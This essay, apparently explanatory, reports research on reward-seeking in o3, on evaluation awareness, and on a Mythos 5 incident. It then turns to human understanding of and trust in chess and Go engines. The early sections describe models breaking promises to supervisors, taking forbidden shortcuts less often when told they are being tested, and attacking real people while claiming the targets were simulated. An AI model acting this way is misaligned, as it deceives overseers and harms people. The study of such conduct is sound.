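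Examples like this are rare in ordinary use because graders usually reward what the user and the developer want, so a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what the models believed. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the model on different sets. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Neither style was better, and the documents described what people and graders wanted, but not how AI models behaved.

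Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a style, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

where R is the share of answers written in style f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, a model that always follows the other party has a gap of −1, and a model that ignores both has a gap of 0.

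This design avoids two problems. If the team had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised the test. In a trial, one model recognised the test and chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. If the documents had described only one party's wishes, the model might have assumed that everyone shared them. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must support the law.

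To check the measure, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The measure nearly always identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style of code. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

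The main experiment compared four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. Their preferences among those other parties changed much less. This counts against the possibility that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have affected every comparison. But the trend was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the team doesn't know why.

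Code style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
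|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that the documents made it dishonest. Once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only that behaviour would have had good reason to call the model honest. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

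The models' written reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this measure. The two versions of o3 differed greatly in their sensitivity to the grader's wishes, but both wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests aimed at reward-seeking.

The result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that used the same method and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. A course project on one model can't overturn the result for o3, and Olmo has probably had far less reinforcement learning. But it suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't automatically make it seek reward. The o3 versions are also old now, and OpenAI never released them in this form.

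### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test rather than in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

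Anthropic reports a lower figure for a narrower condition. Its investigators looked inside the network for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or even in which direction.

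### Does awareness mean deceit?

A model that recognises a safety test isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, just as a learner driver isn't a fraud for knowing that the passenger is an examiner. Safety tests are often contrived, and a model that has read about thousands of them ought to recognise some. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. This consistency is what matters for safety, and a model could have it even if it noticed every test.

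Misbehaviour also doesn't have to come from a plan. A model can learn a narrow trick for passing coding tests without reasoning about who wrote them. This kind of specification gaming is a serious fault, but it is much more like Cicero's made-up girlfriend than a conspiracy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current AIs as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles a motive to perform well in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of such motives, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

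A model that thinks it is being tested can do harm without any evident wish to fool the testers. In a July 2026 accident during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the accident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid arguments for this. If that were an honest mistake, the remedy would be to make the model better at telling tests from reality.

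But the model also often attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that adopts convenient beliefs about who is real is dangerous whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

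A more direct way to test how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to tell it that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

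The change in Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An innocent explanation is that the added line may have told the model that somebody cared how it did the task, so shortcuts were unwelcome. A useful control would be a line that says the user cares about the method but doesn't mention a test. If that line reduced cheating just as much, the model was probably responding to clearer instructions. If only the mention of a test had an effect, that would be much stronger evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested than when it thinks it is working for a customer.

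The method of Højmark and colleagues can also help distinguish a shallow habit from reward-seeking. A model with a shallow habit should keep using its trick after it learns that the grader no longer rewards it, while a reward-seeker should drop the trick and look for whatever the grader now rewards. Repeating the test on unrelated tasks would show whether a model has one consistent aim or a collection of bad habits. Van der Weij's framework also suggests training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on a few environments and the other on many, and comparing their gaps. If the copy with more varied training didn't favor the grader more, that would be evidence against the prediction.

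Even a large gap on Højmark and colleagues' measure wouldn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may be protecting some other goal, for example by avoiding changes that its developers would make if they knew about the goal. Once approval no longer mattered, a model with a hidden goal could begin to pursue that goal, while a model that wanted only approval would have no particular plan.

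XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the same scenario and changing only whether the newer models believe they are being tested. If the improvement came from training, it should persist when the models believe the situation is real.

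## Can people understand what a superhuman player knows, and would that hold for a general AI?

Understanding a superhuman player can mean predicting the result, predicting its moves, following the reasons for them afterwards, or learning to use its knowledge. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A club player who loses to Stockfish knew beforehand that the engine would win, but couldn't have named the move that would decide the game. Afterwards, with the engine's help, the player may see why that move was strong and still be unable to find one like it next time. The evidence from chess and Go is different for each ability.

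### Predicting the result but not the moves

Nobody much weaker than Stockfish can predict all of its moves. Anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish by making the move they predicted in each position. Many single moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing a piece, but predicting all of Stockfish's moves means guessing correctly for a whole game. Someone who guessed each move correctly 90% of the time would get all 40 moves in a game right only about 1.5% of the time.

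The best-known surprise is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Such surprises can become rarer. The same article reports that human moves have matched those of a similar program much more often since one became publicly available in 2017.

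The result of a game against Stockfish is far easier to predict than its moves. A rating advantage of 850 points gives the engine an expected score above 0.99, and we can calculate that without knowing any of the moves. Similarly, people expect a locksmith to open a door without knowing which tool the locksmith will use. But that prediction depends on knowing the locksmith's goal as well as their skill. We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers built it to win.

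Suppose instead that an engine tries to win with probability w, and otherwise tries just as skilfully to lose. If it scores 0.99 when it wants to win and 0.01 when it wants to lose, its expected score is

0.99w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.01 + 0.98w

When w is 1, this gives the familiar 0.99. When w is 0.5, it gives 0.5, the same as for two equal players, and making the engine stronger wouldn't help anyone predict the winner. We could then predict only that the engine will probably succeed at whatever it is trying to do.

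People are in a similar position with a general AI whose goal is uncertain, except that there are far more than two goals it might have. Its developers can't find out which one it has just by watching it work, because different goals often lead to the same behaviour in ordinary tasks. A prediction that the AI will achieve its goal is therefore consistent with it either curing a disease or falsifying a clinical trial.

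Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people could still predict some of what a superintelligent AI would do, because very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Chess only partly supports this. An engine built to win and one built to draw will both protect their king, but one built to lose will expose it. Bostrom's argument gives good reason to expect certain dangers from a broad range of goals, but people can't use it to work out which goal a particular AI has or how far the AI would go in pursuing it.

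### Following the reasons afterwards

*The Engine Is An Oracle*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, argues that chess players are often too quick to dismiss an engine's surprising suggestion as an "engine move" that no human could understand. Its author checks about four fast games a day with an engine and can't remember the last time its advice made no sense. When a move looks puzzling, the author plays the natural alternative and sees how the engine exploits it. The essay recommends starting with large swings in the evaluation, such as a jump from 0 to +5, and ignoring differences of less than half a point.

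This is good advice, but it leads amateurs to the cases that are easiest to understand. A large swing usually means somebody blundered, and blunders tend to have simple refutations. Much of an engine's advantage over a grandmaster comes from the subtle differences that, according to the essay, amateurs should ignore.

Barak and Edelman describe a much harder case, in which an engine gives up its queen because it has a good answer to every reply, another good answer to every reply after that, and so on. The only explanation of the sacrifice may then be an enormous tree of moves. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a five-turn justification contains 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play.

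A human explanation can be much shorter if most replies are obviously bad. With three serious replies at each turn instead of 30, the tree has 3⁵, or 243, lines. If nearly all of them fail for the same reason, perhaps because the king has no escape square, one sentence covers them. A deep search can produce a move that is easy to explain. The moves that are hopeless to explain are those where each reply fails for a different reason.

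In *Chess and Antirealism*, the philosopher Kahn argues that losing to engines is evidence that experts don't understand winning moves. Amateurs playing someone stronger often see their position get steadily worse and know they are going to lose, but have no idea why. Kahn thinks the best players in the world are in the same situation against engines. Kahn reasons that their insight leads them to different moves from the engine's, since otherwise they would at least draw, and that they can't carry out its calculations either. Kahn considers the argument even stronger for AlphaZero, because its analysis is "entirely opaque to humans".

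Kahn argues that understanding a move means being able to explain how it gains an advantage in pieces, position or strategy, and that an engine's arithmetic alone doesn't provide that explanation. A person could in principle perform each step of the calculation without grasping the whole, and a team that repeated it by hand would have forgotten the beginning by the time it reached the end. Kahn is answering the objection that calculators multiply faster than people, yet nobody concludes that people don't understand multiplication.

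This is a reasonable account of understanding, but defeat is a crude measure of it. A player can understand nearly every move of a game and still lose because of two or three. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, a new version called AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie. If consistent losses show that a player doesn't understand winning moves, then the program that beat Ke Jie didn't understand them either, and only the strongest player at any time could. It seems better to treat understanding as a matter of degree and these defeats as a sign of how incomplete it is.

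Kahn also argues that because the universe is far more complex than chess, if complexity keeps experts from understanding winning moves, there is good reason to think that scientists' best theories about unobservable things, such as subatomic particles, are wrong. Kahn presents this as one of several arguments and does not claim it is decisive. Its weakness is that a complex world can have simple laws. Heninger's pinball table follows rules from school geometry, even though nobody can predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces. Physicists can likewise be right about how particles behave without being able to calculate all the consequences.

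### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers can test Kahn's claim that AlphaZero is entirely opaque by looking inside the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched it for ideas that human players use. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

The team defined a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The team added 116 of its own.

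As AlphaZero's network processes a position, each main layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. For every concept and layer, the team fitted a probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the activations z:

ĉ = w·z + b

The weights w say how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. The team chose them using up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and then tested the probe on other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

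r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The team kept the formula simple so that a high score would mean the network had already done most of the work. As controls, it also fitted probes to the raw board position and to random numbers in place of a concept.

AlphaZero was trained without human games or any part of Stockfish. Yet by the tenth layer of the trained network, a probe could estimate Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network was looking ahead to some extent even without its search. Early in training, the network's evaluations depended mostly on who had more pieces. King safety and mobility became important later.

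Some of the probes' errors can also be explained. The researchers examined the positions with the largest errors and found 12 in which the probe rated White's position much more favorably than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore the possible capture because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating the result, whereas AlphaZero's network often has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange.

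The probes did badly on several human concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A high score shows that information about a concept is present, but the network may not use it, or the probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues also left out AlphaZero's search, which has a large influence on its moves. Still, their results make it hard to argue that the network is completely opaque. It taught itself chess and arrived at many of the ideas that people had, but the results leave open what else it knows.

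### Teaching grandmasters something new

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They collected positions in which two versions of the program, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions are a good place to find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

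For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse line. They favoured lists in which most weights were zero. Each v then represents something that the preferred line has more of, and the researchers treated it as a candidate concept. They used a reversed version of the condition for plans that avoid something.

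Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them in two ways. It first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version practised on some of those positions and was tested on others. A concept passed only if this practice helped more than practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then compared each remaining concept with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns described it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

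McGrath and colleagues had left open whether AlphaZero uses the concepts that researchers find in its network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, provides some evidence that it does. Schut and colleagues took puzzles on known strategic themes and pushed the network's activations slightly in the direction of the matching concept. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles, so at least some of these directions affect its moves.

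The pupils were four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, because the method doesn't describe them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

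| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25% to 47%. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them this way was new to the grandmaster. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

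Other lessons failed. One concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lesson but rejected the right move in another one afterward. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, and Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on old habits.

The results are promising but weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder check, which ignores the size of the changes, is less convincing. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time.

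A larger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, although the researchers had used such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. The players may therefore have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. If the lessons did work, the grandmasters learned to use some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but even the researchers have described that knowledge only vaguely.

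### What players learned from AI on their own

Go provides evidence from many more people. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed over 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to compare each move's chances of winning with those of alternatives. After AlphaGo appeared, the quality of human moves rose, and players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before.

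*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes it likely that AI caused the improvement, which timing alone can't show. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Another study it discusses found that the quality of moves had been fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most.

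These averages don't show whether players understood the new ideas or memorised them. A move that is new in human history may still be a copy of a program's move, especially in the opening, where positions recur from game to game. Players have many chances to copy, since the programs are now ubiquitous in serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A better test of understanding would use positions that neither the players nor their programs had studied, as Schut and colleagues did with their new puzzles.

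In chess, the same kind of AI had less effect on human play. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021. The quality of those decisions mostly rose steadily, and the best young players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong chess programs and the internet reached their homes. Neural-network engines brought no clear improvement among the very best players. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made his style very different, but a new style doesn't necessarily lead to better moves.

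One likely reason for the difference is that chess players had already been studying with superhuman engines for about a decade, whereas Go players got their first superhuman program to learn from almost overnight. The chess data also stop only about three years after AlphaZero's games became widely available. If earlier exposure to engines does explain the difference, people may learn a lot from the first system that surpasses them and less from each one after it, even if the later systems are much stronger.

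A perfect player's best move can be bad advice for a person who doesn't understand how to follow it up. Suppose a move gives a 95% chance of winning if the player follows it up correctly and 20% otherwise. A player with a 40% chance of finding the right follow-up will win with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 50%. A simpler move that gives this player a 70% chance would be better advice, even if an engine rates it lower. According to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), if an adviser can step in only once, the best suggestion is the move with the highest expected result given how the person will play afterwards. Stockfish instead recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows. An adviser can therefore help people more by allowing for what they don't understand, though this doesn't teach them the stronger plan.

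### Perfect moves without a short explanation

Computers have solved chess for positions with only a few pieces left. An endgame table lists the result of perfect play in every such position, along with the moves that achieve it. To build one, a program works backwards from the end of the game. It first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and those left unmarked are draws.

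The table is always correct, but it contains no reasons for its moves. People can supply reasons for some endings. For example, to win with a king and rook against a lone king, a beginner needs to learn little more than how to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

The ending of two bishops against a knight is much harder. For more than a century, chess books treated it as a draw if the defender could reach a certain defensive set-up. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database showing that the bishops usually win, though they may need up to 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British authority on chess endings, then tried to learn the ending from the database in a project with the AI researcher Donald Michie. He did not fully master it, even after long work with perfect answers to study.

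No one could have memorised the answers. Five pieces can be arranged on 64 squares in about a billion ways (64⁵). Symmetry cuts this to roughly an eighth, but looking at each remaining position for one second would still take about four years without sleep.

Michie called the range of knowledge that people can handle the "human window". A person can remember only so many patterns and calculate only so many steps. An endgame table is outside the window because it requires an enormous memory, although it requires almost no calculation. A pure search is also outside it, because it requires little memory but far too much calculation. Human experts work in between, using a stock of patterns and a little calculation to fit them to the position. Michie argued that designers should keep the knowledge in important systems inside this window so that the people responsible for those systems could follow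 them.

The window also shows why a useful explanation has to be quick to apply as well as short. The procedure for building the table can be described in a few sentences, and in a sense it explains every move in the table. But applying it takes far more steps than anyone can carry out at the board.

Roycroft was only one learner, and somebody may yet find a simple method for the bishops. Still, his experience helps balance the study by Schut and colleagues, who chose their concepts partly because they were easy to teach. Their results suggest that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but can't show how much. A superhuman player could teach people a lot and still base many of its best decisions on knowledge they can't learn.

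### When the AI can explain itself

A general AI has an advantage over a chess engine as a teacher because it can answer questions in words. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) calls chess engines "silent experts" and notes that ordinary language models give plausible explanations but play weakly. It presents QUEEN, a model that plays at grandmaster level and explains its moves in English. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that explanations from superhuman models might speed up human learning.

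A player can check such an explanation. If it states that a queen move keeps an enemy knight off an important square, the player can look at the board and see whether it does. It hardly matters whether this is why the model chose the move, as long as the reason is a good one. The player can also try the idea in the next game and find out within an hour or so whether it works.

Someone who takes advice from a general AI often has neither of these checks. Suppose an AI recommends a drug because of a pattern in a million medical records. The doctor hasn't read the records and can't see the pattern by examining the patient. If the patient recovers, that may be luck. The doctor therefore has to rely more on the AI's explanation, so it's important that the explanation is true.

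An AI's explanation of itself can be false without any intention to deceive. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, a correct method taught in school but not what it had done. It had learned both to add and to explain addition, and nothing had forced its explanation to match its method. If an AI also has a motive to mislead, its explanations may be less accurate and the errors harder to find.

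Researchers can try to get around the problem by looking inside a general AI, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. But their probes needed the correct value of each concept for a hundred thousand positions, which Stockfish could calculate automatically. No program can determine whether a plan is honest or a treatment is in the patient's interest in each of a hundred thousand real situations. The probes also find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut and colleagues' method avoids that limitation, but it relied on AlphaZero's search to identify better lines and on grandmasters who could practise the concepts it found.

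Some evidence suggests that checking an AI's advice against results matters as much as having it explained. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. When people received both explanations and feedback on how their decisions had turned out, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations but no feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. According to the paper, the pattern may not be causal, since the experiments weren't designed to vary people's opportunities to learn. But it fits the experience of chess players, who get feedback after every game.

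People's sense of having understood is a poor substitute for feedback. Other researchers could borrow the design of the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which taught people two basic tactics, forks and pins, by recommending moves in practice puzzles. One group got no explanation, another got an empty explanation that served as a placebo, and a third got an explanation they could act on. Separate puzzles then tested what they had learned. Using the empty explanation as a control lets researchers tell whether people learned from the content or merely felt better for having been told something.

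Barak and Edelman give a more hopeful reason why a general AI might be easier to follow than a chess engine. They describe an AI adviser that can explain how a decision would improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which a manager could understand. They contrast this adviser with an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short justification, so people would have to follow it blindly. They doubt that such strategies would be worth much, because the world is too unpredictable for a plan that depends on a precise tree of moves and replies.

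This is a good argument about long plans, because a plan that has to survive many unforeseen events probably needs to work for some general reason, and people can often understand general reasons. It doesn't cover knowledge that is hard to follow because it combines thousands of small clues, such as faint patterns in medical scans. A decision based on those clues could have immediate value even if it had no explanation that a doctor could use.

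When people can't understand the best decision, they can insist on one they do understand and accept a somewhat worse result. Chess players can use an engine to measure how much weaker the simpler move is, but a hospital or a government would usually have to ask the AI how much worse the simpler decision is.

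## Why do people trust chess engines, and do the same reasons apply to a general AI?

Chess players regularly follow an engine's advice without knowing why it is good. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Anicker (2025) traced how this habit developed. He used interviews, online forums and 271 hours of live commentary on world championships and the tournaments that choose the challenger, recorded between 2013 and 2024.

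In 2013 the commentators worked without engines to give viewers a human view of the game, but anyone running an engine at home could see at once when they were wrong. Since 2014, broadcasts have shown a bar beside the board with the engine's estimate of which side is ahead and by how much, but not its best move. Commentators now usually start from the bar, and they withdraw or soften an opinion when the bar moves against them. To praise a move the engine rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking".

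Players defer to engines too. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top 20 players, said in 2023 that humans can no longer correct them. The usual measure of how well a person has played is accuracy, or how closely their moves match an engine's choices. Anicker concludes that engines have become the only recognised authority on which moves are objectively good. Players are relying on the best evaluations they have, but these can still be wrong, since a new engine may evaluate the same position differently from an old one.

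### Four grounds for trust

Much of the trust in chess engines comes from their record. They have played an enormous number of games, and a player who consults one is using it for the same task. Anyone who doubts that engines play better than people can test this by playing against one.

A player can also check a piece of advice in minutes by giving the position to a second engine or letting the two engines play it out. Suppose each engine misjudges 1% of positions. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same position only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each engine's errors come from a shared source, both will be wrong at least 0.5% of the time. Stockfish's network learned from Leela's evaluations, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they had learned separately. Checks are still useful because even Stockfish makes errors in some blocked positions.

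A chess engine has no motive to mislead the player, because its input contains no information about the person who will read its advice. If the advice is bad, the player loses a game and starts the next one afresh.

A general AI can lack all four of these advantages. A client may want help merging two companies from an AI that has an excellent record at summarising contracts but none at mergers. A second AI can review the plan, but AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so both may make the same mistake, and nobody can run the merger a hundred times to see which model is right. The AI may have learned to please whoever judges its work. If the merger fails, thousands of people may lose their jobs.

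Even justified trust in a chess move doesn't guarantee a good result. Professionals memorise long sequences of opening moves that an engine has recommended. Anicker found that they often go wrong soon after the opponent leaves the sequence, because they never understood the position they had reached. One commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between computer preparation and a player's own understanding "terrible". A government that adopted an AI's economic plan could have the same problem as soon as another country reacted in a way the plan didn't cover, unless the government could consult the AI again in time.

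### When does an expert deserve trust?

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but agreed on most points.

Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He left the interviews convinced he could foresee how each candidate would do, and he still felt that way after results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. They could do this well because they had seen many fires and because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways.

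Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had plenty of practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because a mistaken intuition can feel exactly like a skilled one.

An expert who meets these conditions doesn't have to be able to explain the judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A hospital would have been right to listen to these nurses before anyone knew what the signs were.

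A chess engine meets both conditions about as well as anything could. The rules of chess never change, and AlphaZero played 44 million training games, each with a definite result.

An AI medical adviser meets these conditions for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as a fairly regular field. An AI that looks for broken bones in X-rays can learn from many thousands of confirmed cases. When an AI recommends a drug to prevent a heart attack 15 years from now, the results take much longer to arrive, and no one can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

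Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The danger is that neither the auditor nor the client can easily see where the skill ends. This could be a greater problem with a general AI, because it answers questions about X-rays and heart attacks equally fluently.

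Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. A medical AI could build up a false record in a similar way. If doctors stopped treating patients it classed as hopeless, most of those patients would die, and its predictions would look accurate.

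A political strategist is much further from meeting the conditions. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasts as close to impossible, citing a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can tell how. An AI's advice about next month's vote might deserve some trust, since AI now does well in forecasting tournaments, but its view of how a constitutional reform will turn out in 30 years deserves much less.

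The failure of human experts doesn't prove that a machine would fail too. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies that compared the judgement of professionals, mostly in psychology and medicine, with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas have an advantage where the cues are weak because they can detect a faint pattern and apply it consistently. But the formulas were often wrong in such fields too. An AI strategist could likewise be better than every human strategist and still not be reliable enough to follow blindly.

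Both conditions concern skill, and a skilled expert can still be dishonest. Practice with prompt feedback could make an AI very good at medicine and equally good at telling hospital managers what they want to hear. To trust its advice, people also need some evidence about its aims.

### What a clean record proves

People often take a long run of successes as evidence of both skill and good behaviour. For independent trials, it's possible to calculate how strong that evidence is. If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

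(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 games without a failure, that limit is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

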